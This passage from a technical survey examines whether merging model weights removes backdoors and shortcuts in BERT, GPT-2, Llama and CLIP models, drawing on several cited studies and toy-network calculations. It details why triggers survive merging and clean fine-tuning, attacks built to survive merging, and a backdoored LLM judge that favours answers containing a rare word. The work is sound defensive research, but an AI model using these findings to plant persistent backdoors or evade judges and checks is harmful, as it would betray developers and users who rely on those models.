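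Then they moved step by step from the weights of one model to those of another, testing each mixture. Around the midpoint between two models with different shortcuts, both shortcuts had mostly disappeared, while accuracy on ordinary reviews held up and sometimes exceeded that of both models. As a control, they replaced the second model with random weights at a similar distance from the base model, and accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell to chance. So accuracy had held up in the first test because both models had learned the ordinary task.

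The single-token and token-in-context models are a partial exception. Both were perfect on the token-in-context examples because their shortcuts are related, but accuracy on those examples still dropped partway between their weights. Two models can give the same answers and still store the rule differently enough for averaging to damage it.

When Zaman and colleagues averaged six models with six different shortcuts, accuracy on the shortcut examples fell close to chance for all six. The averaged model was slightly more accurate on ordinary reviews than the individual models, a statistically significant difference. A single model trained on the pooled data of all six kept most of the shortcuts. Pooling leaves the link between each token pattern and its label intact, so a model can still lower its training loss by using it.

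Pooling worked better for social biases. The test used two classifiers of tweets. In the training data for the first, men had written 80% of the tweets with a positive label and women 80% of those with a negative one. The data for the second had the same imbalance between young and old authors. Pooling the two data sets weakens both correlations, because each set is balanced on the other attribute. The bias measure is demographic parity, the gap between two groups in how often the classifier gives them each label, summed over the labels.

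| Bias | Biased model | Averaged model | Model trained on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.185 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Gender | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.033 |

Averaging lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. The two averages in the table are different models, because Zaman and colleagues chose the proportions separately for each bias. The age-biased model had a weight of 0.3 in one, and the gender-biased model had a weight of 0.6 in the other. After averaging, 34% of the age bias and 39% of the gender bias remained, compared with the 30% and 60% expected if the remaining bias were proportional to the weight of the model that held it. Choosing these proportions required knowing the writers' age and gender, and a defender would have no equivalent information about an unknown backdoor.

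They suggest that models may lose such knowledge abruptly rather than gradually. Accuracy is a poor test of this because predicted labels flip at a threshold even when the model's output changes smoothly. Their experiments on memorized text are more informative because the probability a language model assigns to a text can change gradually.

For these experiments, Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, each on 3,000 passages of news text. A thousand of the passages were the same for all four. The measure of memorization is the average likelihood ratio

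$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{p(x;\theta_{\text{pre}})}{p(x;\theta)},$$

which compares the probability of a text under the original GPT-2 with its probability under the model being tested. Lower values mean stronger memorization. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts new articles, and was 23.48 for the original GPT-2.

| Models averaged | Ratio, text only one model saw | Ratio, text all models saw | Perplexity on new articles |
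|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.25 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 31.60 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.63 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 30.15 |

A ratio of 0.76 may look like almost complete forgetting, because the original GPT-2 has a ratio of 1 by definition. But fine-tuning made the models worse at articles they had not seen. Dividing perplexities gives the ratio that each average should have on a text it had never learned, which is about 1.28 for four models. (For a single model this calculation gives 1.50, and the measured ratio on unseen passages was about 1.48.)

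On a logarithmic scale relative to this baseline, averaging two, three and four models leaves 53%, 36% and 27% of the memorization, very close to a half, a third and a quarter. For three models, the figure stays between 35% and 37% whether they are trained for 5, 10, 15 or 20 epochs. So the dilution argument works surprisingly well for memorized text in GPT-2, and memorization falls gradually as more models are averaged.

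The fraction of a correlation that survives averaging hardly depends on how long the models were trained, but its remaining strength increases with training. The average of three models trained for 20 epochs still favoured their memorized text more strongly than a single model trained for five. If backdoors behave similarly, a strong one could survive averaging that would disable a weaker one.

### Averaging as a defence against text backdoors

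Arora and colleagues tried weight averaging on BERT classifiers of film reviews with five kinds of trigger: rare words, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure, words replaced with synonyms, and many ordinary words that had become correlated with the label. Each attack altered 20% of the training data.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | All six models averaged | Clean model |
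|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Correlated words | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The six models were the five backdoored ones and one clean one. Leaving out the clean model raised attack success for rare words only from 12.7% to 17.3%. A defender therefore doesn't need a model known to be clean, only enough models without the same backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93% throughout.

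For the correlated words, a clean model was already at 41.4%, so most of the 47.5% does not come from the attack. After subtracting this floor, averaging with one clean model left between 27% and 58% of the attack's effect, depending on the trigger. Averaging all six models left between 0% and 15%, less than the one-sixth expected from simple proportionality. The threshold in the two-input network would lead us to expect this.

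Results on other tasks were mostly similar. Averaged over the five triggers, merging reduced the attack success rate for news topic classification from 91.0% to 2.8%, compared with 2.1% for a clean model. For offensive language detection, the rate fell from 96.8% to 50.5%, compared with 42.4% for a clean model. The largest remaining gap was on deciding whether a sentence answers a question, where the rate was 26.5% for the merged model and 15.4% for a clean model.

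More elaborate merging methods made almost no difference on film reviews. Plain averaging reached 23.1%. Fisher merging, which gives more weight to each model's most important parameters, reached an average of 23.5%. TIES, which keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts between their signs, reached 22.8%.

In practice, a defender would probably have to use whatever models are available. Arora and colleagues took eight sentiment classifiers from the public repository Hugging Face, without knowing how they were trained, and merged the backdoored model with every possible pair of them. Attack success fell considerably, although each merge contained only three models.

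The defence also worked on models with about 7 billion parameters. Averaging six versions of a model reduced the success rate of attacks triggered by rare words to 7.0% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Mistral. In a text-generation test, a backdoored language model produced the attacker's chosen string in 98.5% of its answers to triggered prompts. Averaging its weights with those of one clean model reduced this to 2.0%.

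This drop is much larger than for BERT with one clean model, but the numbers are hard to compare because a classifier only has to choose a label, while the language model has to write an entire string correctly. Near misses count as failures, as they did in the fixed-refusal test of Yu and colleagues.

### Why one clean model is sometimes not enough

The outcome with one clean model depends heavily on the model. Arora and colleagues averaged the backdoored film-review classifier with clean classifiers trained on other collections of reviews, and the attack success rates for rare words were:

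| Clean models added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5% |
| Yelp | 84.8% |
| Amazon | 78.0% |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8% |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3% |
| All three | 13.1% |

Averaging in the IMDB model alone barely changed the rate. Dilution by $1/n$ cannot explain why the clean model that lowered it to 59.3% had a larger effect, because each model made up half of its average.

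A small extension of the two-input network suggests a reason. Let $s_k$ be the signal that model $k$ would give a triggered review by itself, without the trigger's effect. If the models differ only in how strongly the first layer passes on the signal, their average outputs

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k + t\right).$$

For a negative review, where every $s_k$ is below zero, the attack succeeds when

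$$t > \sum_{k=1}^{n} |s_k|.$$

The trigger has to outweigh the combined evidence of all the models. A clean model that gives this review a signal of −1 adds 1 to the right-hand side, and one that gives it only −0.2 adds 0.2. Both would label the review correctly on their own, but the second does much less to counter the trigger.

IMDB contains whole reviews, while the backdoored model had trained on single sentences, so the IMDB model may have been less certain about single sentences. Clean accuracy was 91.5% after this merge and 93.0% when the added model had trained on the same data, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Measuring the models' certainty on triggered sentences would test it directly, but the published results don't include this measurement.

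The inequality also helps explain a failure related to training length. When the backdoored model had trained for nine epochs and the clean one for only three, the attack success rate after averaging was 67.3%, clearly higher than for the other combinations of 3, 6 and 9 epochs. Longer training probably strengthened the backdoored model's response to the trigger, while the clean model had less time to build up opposing evidence.

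Larger merges were less sensitive to this. Arora and colleagues tested 200 combinations of six models that had each trained for 3, 6 or 9 epochs, and attack success stayed near the level of a clean model. The share of poisoned training data also mattered little. For the synonym trigger, raising it from 1% to 20% increased the merged model's attack success only from 26.8% to 32.0%.

### Two results that seem to contradict dilution

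Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, proposed defending a backdoored language model by merging it with a clean one. They fine-tune the clean model on, by default, 10% of the clean training set. On a task with six emotion labels, merging reduced one attack's success rate from 99.7% to 8.4% in LLaMA and from 100% to 12.5% in Llama-2, while clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. Adding contradictory information to the prompt, as their full method does, lowered the attack's success rates only slightly further.

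But a similar merge in the same paper kept the backdoor. Chen and colleagues combined a model trained on clean data with another trained on backdoor data, and the merged model had an attack success rate of 83% and a clean accuracy of 92%. They conclude that merging affects backdoors much as it affects other abilities, since a merged model often inherits the abilities of both its sources.

The two backdoored models had different training data. In the merge that worked, the backdoored model had trained on both clean and poisoned examples. Merging reduced its attack success rate from 72% to 8%. Since the rate was only 72% before merging, many triggered inputs were probably already close to the threshold. In the merge that failed, the backdoored model had trained on backdoor data, apparently without clean examples.

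Without clean examples, the second model has little evidence about the true label to set against its own backdoor. Take $t = 1.5$ in the two-input network. If both models know the clean task and give a review $-1$, the average is

$$\frac{-1 - 1 + 1.5}{2} = -0.25,$$

so the attack fails. If the backdoored model gives the review 0 instead, the average is

$$\frac{-1 + 0 + 1.5}{2} = +0.25,$$

and the attack succeeds. Without the trigger, the second average is still −0.5, which is the correct label. High clean accuracy and high attack success can therefore occur in the same merged model, as they did in the experiment.

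This account also fits their finding that the defence became more effective as they trained the clean model on more data, since a better-trained clean model should supply more opposing evidence. The account remains a hypothesis because nobody has measured the terms of the inequality in these models.

In a third merge, Chen and colleagues reversed the roles by merging a model that had both abilities with one that had the backdoor but a clean accuracy of 0%. The merged model had an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 0%, so averaging can remove the useful skill when only one model has it. In the 83% merge, the clean task survived even though it was also missing or weak in one of the models. The model that supplied it had trained on all the clean data, while the one that supplied it in the reversed merge had trained on only a tenth. Whether a skill survives seems to depend on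 how strongly it was trained as well as on how many models have it.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the other mixed result in *BADJUDGE*. They planted backdoors in language models that judge other models' answers. One judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and the other chooses the better of two answers. A rare word in an answer made the first judge give it the top score and the second judge prefer it.

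Such judges are a natural case for merging because developers already average scoring and comparing judges to get one model that does both. Tong and colleagues averaged the two with equal weights. The attack success rate fell from 93.8% to 0% for scores, but only from 95.0% to 58.8% for comparisons. The rate for comparisons was 22.5% before the attack, so about half of the attack's effect on them remained.

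The distance to the threshold could account for the difference. Before the attack, the scoring judge gave these answers an average of 1.5 out of 5, so the trigger had to overcome strong evidence that they were poor. The comparing judge already preferred the answers in more than a fifth of cases and had only one boundary to cross. With only 80 prompts, the 58.8% has a standard error of between 5 and 6 percentage points, so chance could easily have shifted it somewhat but would not explain the gap between 58.8% and 0%.

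In a weaker attack, where the attacker could change the answers in the training data but not their labels, merging raised the rate for comparisons from 31.2% to 46.2%. The backdoor had little effect before merging, since the rate without it was 18.8%. Some of the rise may be noise, but dilution gives no reason to expect any increase.

Tong and colleagues attribute the defence to dilution and cite the results of Arora and colleagues in support. But both of the judges they merged were backdoored, apparently with the same rare word, so their experiment does not test dilution alone. The backdoors manipulated different outputs, but the judges may have learned to detect the trigger in similar ways, and averaging would not dilute any part of the backdoor they shared.

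## How a correlation held in common survives merging

The two judges of Tong and colleagues had apparently learned the same trigger word, so averaging them was not a case of one backdoored model among clean ones. Suppose that $m$ of $n$ two-input networks carry the backdoor in the same two weights and the others are clean. Averaging multiplies both changes by $m/n$, and the merged network outputs

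$$s + \frac{m}{n}\,t.$$

A triggered review with $s = -1$ and $t = 3$ changes its label when $m/n$ exceeds one third. With ten networks and the same distribution of signals as before (a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.25), the results are:

| Backdoored networks out of ten | Output for $s = -1$ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3% |
| 2 | −0.4 | 5% |
| 3 | −0.1 | 34% |
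| 4 | +0.2 | 79% |
| 5 | +0.5 | 98% |

Only the share of backdoored models matters here. Thirty compromised models out of a hundred have the same effect as three out of ten, so merging more models helps only if the additional ones are less likely to carry the backdoor. If the models give a negative review different signals $s_k$, the earlier condition for a successful attack becomes

$$m\,t > \sum_{k=1}^{n} |s_k|.$$

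### The same response in different weights

The backdoored networks do not need to store the response in the same place. Let network A add 1 to the weight from $t$ to hidden unit 1, so that its whole backdoor is in the first layer. Let network B add 1 to the output weight of hidden unit 2, so that its whole backdoor is in the second. Both output $s + t$. Their average contains half of each change and outputs

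$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}t + \tfrac{1}{2}t = s + t.$$

The two backdoor vectors have no weight in common and their cosine is 0, yet averaging does not weaken the backdoor at all.

Separate storage does matter when the response depends on a product of changes. Suppose the base network has two spare hidden units, the third and fourth, whose weights are all zero. Network C passes $t$ into the third unit and reads it out, both with a weight of 1, and network D does the same with the fourth. Both again output $s + t$. When their weights are averaged, each path contributes only $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of $t$, so the merged network outputs $s + 0.5t$. With $n$ such networks, each using its own unit, the response to $t$ is $t/n$.

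The linear approximation from the discussion of weight disentanglement shows what separates the two cases. If it holds, then

$$f\Big(x;\theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \tau_k\Big) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_k f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau_k),$$

so the merged model's output is the average of the original models' outputs. A response that all of them have survives, wherever each one stores it.

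*From Parameters to Feature Space* relies on a similar regularity called cross-task linearity. For models fine-tuned from the same base model, the activations of the merged model at each layer are close to the average of the original models' activations. The paper also bounds the error. If the weights of two models differ by $\delta$, and the merge gives them shares of $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the gap between the merged output and the averaged outputs is at most

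$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the output along the line between the models. For the review with $s = -1$ and $t = 3$, this gives 0.79 for networks A and B, whose actual gap is 0. For C and D it gives 1.58, and their actual gap is 1.5. The bound grows with the square of the distance, so two models that store the same response differently are more likely to lose it in a merge if long fine-tuning has moved them far apart.

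### Contributors who train on the same data

The most obvious way for models to acquire a common backdoor is through shared training data. Several developers may unknowingly fine-tune on the same poisoned public data set. Attackers can also deliberately plant the same trigger in several models, and module switching is meant to handle this case.

Zaman and colleagues tested a harmless version with two BERT classifiers of film reviews. Both learned the token-in-context shortcut. One also learned the ordered-pair shortcut, and the other learned a rule based on whether at least one of two tokens was of a certain type. When the researchers interpolated between the two models' weights, the shared shortcut survived with a small drop in accuracy, while the other two mostly faded.

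Their experiments on memorized text show the same contrast. Averaging four GPT-2 models preserved about 87% of the memorization of passages all four had seen and 27% of the memorization of passages only one had seen, measured relative to text a model has never learned and on the logarithmic scale used earlier. In a repeat with BERT, the likelihood ratio rose from 0.15 to only 0.17 for shared passages, but to 0.23 for passages in one model's training data, close to the 0.25 that a single model had on passages it had never seen.

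*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found this pattern in image models trained with controlled visual cues. Merging preserved or strengthened what the models shared, while the rest degraded quickly. Merging models from successive stages of one training process worked better than merging models trained in parallel. By the same logic, a backdoor learned at an early stage would probably persist in every later model unless further training removed it.

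Zaman and colleagues argue that averaging preserves shared knowledge because the models store it in the same weights. Identical changes do survive averaging, but networks A and B show that changes don't have to be in the same weights to survive. Zaman and colleagues' Fisher overlaps can't settle the question, because they don't cover a shortcut that both models had learned.

Networks C and D may also explain why averaging the single-token and token-in-context models damaged an ability that both had. If each model had its own detector, averaging would have weakened both. This could be tested directly by fine-tuning one model's early layers and another's late layers on the same harmless shortcut, then averaging the two models. If the shortcut survived, the location-based explanation would be wrong for real networks too.

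### Weaknesses inherited from the base model

Models can also share a correlation because they all inherited it. Pawlak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger in their experiments with CLIP. A fixed patch, such as a white square, works only after someone has trained a model to respond to it. An inherent trigger is a pattern chosen to exploit a weakness already in the base model. Fine-tuned models tend to keep that weakness, so the trigger can work on a merge of clean models. Fixed patches had no effect on such merges.

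The difference is large when one model in the merge is backdoored. Pawlak and colleagues merged such a model either with nine clean models for the same task or with five clean models for other tasks, and measured these attack success rates:

| Merge and trigger | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models, same task, fixed patch | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ten models, same task, inherent trigger | 27.3% | 84.0% |
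| Six models, different tasks, fixed patch | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Six models, different tasks, inherent trigger | 99.9% | 99.9% |

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary backdoors succeeded on fewer than 20% of triggered inputs after merging, because merging scales down each model's contribution. It also found that an attacker who designs a backdoor to survive merging can succeed by contributing a single model.

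A small inherited response can make one backdoored model much more effective. Suppose that the base network outputs $s + 0.3t$ instead of $s$. The review with $s = -1$ and $t = 3$ then gets −0.1, so the weakness alone does not flip the label. If nine clean descendants keep the weakness and a tenth model outputs $s + t$, the average response is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.3 + 1}{10}\,t = 0.37\,t,$$

and the review's output is +0.11. Without the weakness it would be −0.7. The label still flips in a merge of twenty models, because averaging dilutes only the part that the backdoored model added.

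This also changes the baseline, because part of the 84% on ImageNet100 would remain even if nobody had planted a backdoor. The 84% should be compared with the same trigger's rate on a merge of clean models. The 0.3% measured for a fixed patch can't be used to estimate the rate for clean models.

Inherent triggers became less effective as more clean models for the same task were merged, but not when the merged models were for different tasks. Pawlak and colleagues attribute this difference to the task vectors. Vectors from different tasks had cosine similarities close to 0, so learning the other tasks interfered little with the weakness the trigger exploits. Vectors for the same task had cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.56, so fine-tuning had moved those models in partly the same direction. If that shared movement weakened the trigger, averaging the models would preserve the effect.

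The inherited weakness depends on the base model. The figures above all come from a version of CLIP that divides images into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. In a larger version with squares of 14 by 14 pixels, the inherent trigger succeeded on at most 0.3% of images after ten models were merged. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that a trigger of 22 by 22 pixels works poorly when it is larger than one square. With ConvNeXt, an image encoder of a different design, the trigger's success rates were 11.0% on CIFAR-100 and 4.0% on ImageNet100.

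### How similar different backdoors are

If backdoors exploit the same weakness, their backdoor vectors might resemble each other. Pawlak and colleagues measured the average cosine between pairs of vectors on three data sets:

| Pair of vectors | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two task vectors | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Two backdoor vectors, inherent triggers | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
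| Two backdoor vectors, fixed patches | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| One of each kind of backdoor vector | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Backdoor vectors for inherent triggers are more similar to each other than task vectors for the same task are. More surprisingly, the vector for an inherent trigger is more similar to the vector for a fixed patch than the vectors for two fixed patches are to each other.

One common direction could explain most of this. Suppose that every backdoor vector is the sum of a component in this direction and an individual component, and that the common component is larger for inherent triggers. The cosine for a mixed pair would then be the square root of the product of the cosines for the two kinds of unmixed pair. This gives 0.48, 0.58 and 0.55 for the three data sets, which is clearly below the measured value on ImageNet100 and slightly below on the other two.

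But the common direction might not be a response to triggers. If two backdoor vectors are computed by subtracting the same clean model, both include that model's accidental features. Two vectors containing only accidental differences between training runs would then have a cosine of about 0.5. The cosines for fixed patches are no higher than that, so they are convincing evidence of a common response to triggers only if each vector has its own clean model. The higher cosines for inherent triggers are harder to explain this way.

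Tests of transfer are more direct. Pawlak and colleagues added one backdoor's vector to a model and checked whether another backdoor became more effective. The effect was strong when the two backdoors differed only in the random seed or the patch's position, and weaker when they had different target classes or came from different tasks. A fixed patch's vector strengthened an inherent trigger, but an inherent trigger's vector did not strengthen a fixed patch. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

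The effect across positions suggests that the models learned something more general than a response to a patch in one corner. Weaker transfer across target classes makes sense, because part of each backdoor vector has to push the output towards a particular label.

### Subtracting the vector of a known trigger

Pawlak and colleagues used transfer as a defence. The defender plants a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a white square, in their own model, computes its backdoor vector and subtracts a scaled copy during merging. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data. If the attacker's backdoor shares a component with the white-square backdoor, the subtraction should weaken the attacker's backdoor.

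This can cancel only part of the unknown vector. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.50, subtracting one at the best scale still leaves 87% of the other's length. At a cosine of 0.67, it leaves 75%. The defence would be strong only if the common component accounted for a much larger share of the backdoor's effect than of the backdoor vector's length, or if the attack were already close to its threshold.

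The published results are modest. In the merges of ten models, subtracting the white square's vector at a scale of 0.3 lowered the inherent trigger's success rate from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet100. At a scale of 0.5, the rates fell to 11.1% and 50.7%, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points on both data sets. Results varied widely, and the 50.7% average had a standard deviation of 17 points. Against an attack that Pawlak and colleagues strengthened, the success rate on ImageNet100 stayed above 99%. They call the method a simple baseline, which seems right.

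The subtraction did worse in a test by other researchers. *From Parameters to Feature Space* applied it to a merge of six CLIP models for different tasks, one of them backdoored by an attack designed for merging. The attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 63.6% to 42.9%. Accuracy fell by about 6 points on photographs of pets and by about 40 on satellite images. When the attacker had used LoRA, the subtraction lowered attack success from 86.1% to 8.6%, but clean accuracy again fell by about 20 points.

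So the small loss that Pawlak and colleagues measured does not carry over to merges of models for different tasks, at least at the scale used in this test. A white square's vector probably contains changes that matter to only some tasks. When all ten merged models have learned the same task, the others may make up for such damage, but in a mixed merge only one model has learned each task.

*From Parameters to Feature Space* proposes a defence that works on features. The defence learns a pattern that shifts the merged model's features as a trigger might, trains an additional model to resist such patterns, and averages that model with the merged one. By cross-task linearity, the averaged model's features should be close to an average of the two models' features, so the training can aim for good behaviour at any point on the line between them. In the same test, the defence lowered the attack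 success rate to 0.5% and left clean accuracy at 58.7%. Against an attack adapted to the defence, the figures were 2.4% and 57.1%. The comparison comes from the method's developers, so independent replication would be useful here too.

### Succession and transfer between tasks

In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six CLIP models, each for a different task. Two of the models, both for satellite images, had backdoors. After plain averaging, the triggers still worked on 86% of test images for one of these tasks and 100% for the other. They call this backdoor succession. With the most accurate merging method they tested, the triggers still worked 71% of the time on average across the two tasks.

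Here only one model in six had been fine-tuned on the task under attack, so dilution by $1/n$ might seem to predict a better result. However, the clean skill is diluted as well. Let $s_0$ be the base model's signal on a triggered input, and let fine-tuning on the task add $s_1$ for the true label and $t$ for the trigger. If the other models' fine-tuning has no effect on this task, the merged output is

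$$s_0 + \frac{s_1 + t}{n}.$$

With $s_0$ and $s_1$ negative, the attack succeeds when $t > |s_1| + n|s_0|$. If the base model has learned nothing about the task, $s_0$ is 0 and the condition no longer depends on the number of merged models. A backdoor that meets it then survives a merge of any size, because merging shrinks the backdoor's effect and everything that opposes it at the same rate. If the base model already does the task well, adding models helps defend against the attack, because it increases $n|s_0|$.

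A further experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this account. For each task with a backdoored model, they added a clean model for the same task. Mean attack success over all six tasks was 29.5%, compared with 53.8% for the original averaged model. Clean accuracy was much higher, at 83.8% instead of 71.5%, so the two merges may have differed in more than the extra models. But attack success was also below the 37.7% for the most accurate ordinary method in the first experiment.

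Yang and colleagues use "backdoor transfer" to mean the spread of a backdoor's effect to tasks whose own models are clean. Their main example is SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The trigger succeeded on 36% of images in the clean SVHN model. After merging by averaging, it succeeded on 73% when two of the merged models were backdoored and on 89% when four were. It also succeeded on 89% in an SVHN model with its own backdoor.

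The rise with two backdoored models may instead be due to lost accuracy. Averaging lowered clean accuracy on SVHN from 96% to 66%, and a model that is less certain of the true label is easier to push towards another one. RegMean, a merging method designed to match the activations of the original models, kept accuracy at 93%, and its attack success rate was only 43%. With four backdoored models, however, RegMean still had 91% accuracy, but its attack success rate was 70%. Lost accuracy can't explain that rate, so the backdoor probably did transfer with four backdoored models.

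Backdoors do not transfer to every task. On images of textures, the other task whose model was clean in both experiments, the rates after averaging were 26% with two backdoored models and 22% with four, compared with 23% for the clean model alone. *From Parameters to Feature Space* used a looser measure of transfer, the share of images from other tasks whose predicted label changed when the trigger was added, whether or not the new label was the attacker's. Merging raised this share from 56% to 70% in one combination of tasks and from 32% to 88% in another. The high starting values suggest that the triggers disturb clean models too.

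Yang and colleagues attribute transfer to a region of weights that all tasks use. If a backdoor changes that region, the change affects every task in the merged model. Networks A and B show that two models can combine their responses without such a region, but the explanation is plausible for a task whose own model never learned the trigger.

### Merging with two masks

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called defence-aware merging, which selects the fine-tuned weights to keep. Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, the method first uses only unlabelled test data to compute a stand-in trigger for each task, in the form of a small change to the images. One mask then marks weights where the tasks interfere, and a second marks weights sensitive to the stand-in trigger. The method resets the marked weights to their base-model values and merges the rest. In practice, Yang and colleagues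 used a single mask and trained it on both goals at once.

| Merge of six models | Clean accuracy | Attack success, all tasks | Attack success, backdoored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two backdoored, most accurate ordinary method | 85.9% | 37.7% | 70.8% |
| Two backdoored, defence-aware merging | 85.2% | 35.8% | 64.5% |
| Four backdoored, most accurate ordinary method | 86.6% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| Four backdoored, defence-aware merging | 85.9% | 36.1% | 34.0% |

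The clean models had an average attack success rate of 24.8% by themselves. The defence removed about 15% of the attack success above that rate with two backdoored models and 44% with four. Accuracy fell by less than one point in both cases, but on one of the satellite tasks the trigger still worked on more than 80% of images.

The mask clearly reduced attack success only when it was trained for both of its goals. With four backdoored models, a mask trained only to reduce interference raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.6%, but also raised attack success from 40.7% to 44.8%. A merging method that preserves more of what each model learned can also preserve more of a backdoor. A mask trained only against the stand-in trigger lowered accuracy to about 80% and left attack success nearly unchanged at 40.1%.

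The method assumes the base model is clean. Resetting a weight to its base value removes what a contributor added there but also restores any weakness the base model had. Resetting could therefore undo the partial protection that fine-tuning provided against an inherent trigger.

### Responses that appear only after merging

In all these cases, at least one model responded to the trigger before the merge. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that show no backdoor when tested alone can have a high attack success rate once merged.

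Under the linear approximation, merging clean models cannot create a backdoor, because an average of outputs that ignore the trigger also ignores it. A backdoor that appears only after merging must therefore come from interactions between the changes in different models, which the approximation leaves out. Because the merged model can have a backdoor even when every contributed model tests clean, a defender also has to test the merged model, and repeat the test whenever the models or their proportions change.

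## What retraining on clean data removes and what it leaves

In the two-input network, clean fine-tuning does nothing to the backdoor, at least at first. The backdoor consists of two weights of 0.5: $w_1$, from $t$ to hidden unit 1, and $w_2$, from hidden unit 2 to the output. With $L$ for the loss, $f$ for the output, $a$ for the output weight of hidden unit 1 and $h_2$ for the value of hidden unit 2, the gradients are

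$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,a\,t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,h_2.$$

On clean data, $t = 0$ and $h_2 = 0$, so both gradients are exactly zero, whatever the labels are. If the clean outputs already match their targets, the other weights don't change either, and no amount of fine-tuning on this data weakens the backdoor.

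*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) argues that fine-tuning a linear classifier cannot change its weights in any direction perpendicular to all the fine-tuning examples. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example, so training can change the weights only along combinations of the examples. A thousand CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 numbers each, leave at least 2,072 independent directions unchanged. On average, a random trigger would have about two thirds of its squared length in those directions.

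### What breaks the zero gradient

Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on clean data restores the weights that the clean task needs but not the ones that only the trigger uses, so those keep shrinking, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, such a weight takes about 139,000 steps to halve, and 3,000 steps shrink it by only 1.5%.

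Training reduces the response to the trigger faster when the clean data varies along the trigger direction. Suppose that $t$ varies around 0 on clean inputs and is unrelated to the label. With squared error, a response of $r$ to $t$ then adds $r^2\,\text{Var}(t)$ to the expected loss, and training reduces $r$ at a rate proportional to that variance. If $t$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, $r$ still shrinks, but a hundred times more slowly than with a standard deviation of 1.

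Because some hidden units serve both tasks, clean fine-tuning strengthens the response to the trigger. The weight from $s$ to hidden unit 2 starts at 0, but its gradient isn't zero, because $w_2$ gives that unit an effect on the output. The logistic loss falls as correct outputs get larger, so training raises this weight and hidden unit 2 begins to carry the signal. This gives $w_2$ a gradient on clean data too, and training increases it. The output weight of hidden unit 1 also grows.

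The attack can still become less successful, because the network's response to the signal grows faster than its response to the trigger. When small gradient steps have made the response to the signal 9.6 times as strong as before, the response to the trigger is 2.3 times as strong. For the distribution of reviews used earlier (mean −1, standard deviation 0.25), attack success falls from almost 100% to 14%. A defender who looked only at attack success would conclude that most of the backdoor was gone, even though the trigger moves the output more than it did at the start.

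A larger learning rate has no direct effect on a weight whose gradient is exactly zero. It can still matter in a deep network because the other weights move further, which changes what each layer passes to the next.

### Two opposite predictions about entanglement

By the zero-gradient argument, a backdoor that is separate from the clean task should persist because clean training doesn't change it, while one entangled with the clean task should fade. But one can also argue that the entangled backdoor is the one that should persist, because it relies on features that the clean task needs and clean training preserves those features.

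Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found support for the second prediction in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 networks by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data, then fine-tuned the networks on clean images. In some runs they retrained all the weights, and in others only the last layer, which turns the network's final features into class scores.

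With 10% or more of the training data poisoned (5% for one of the attacks), both methods worked. Retraining only the last layer brought attack success below 5% and cost at most 2.5 percentage points of clean accuracy. With less poison, both mostly failed. These are the averages over the four attacks at poisoning shares of 1% and 0.5%:

| Clean fine-tuning of | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
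|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Last layer only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| All weights | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| All weights, starting from a new random last layer | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| All layers except a new random last layer, kept fixed | 91.8% | 15.1% |

The results differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. At a share of 1%, fine-tuning all the weights left an ordinary patch trigger with a success rate of 99.8%, but lowered another attack's success rate from 79.5% to 30.2%.

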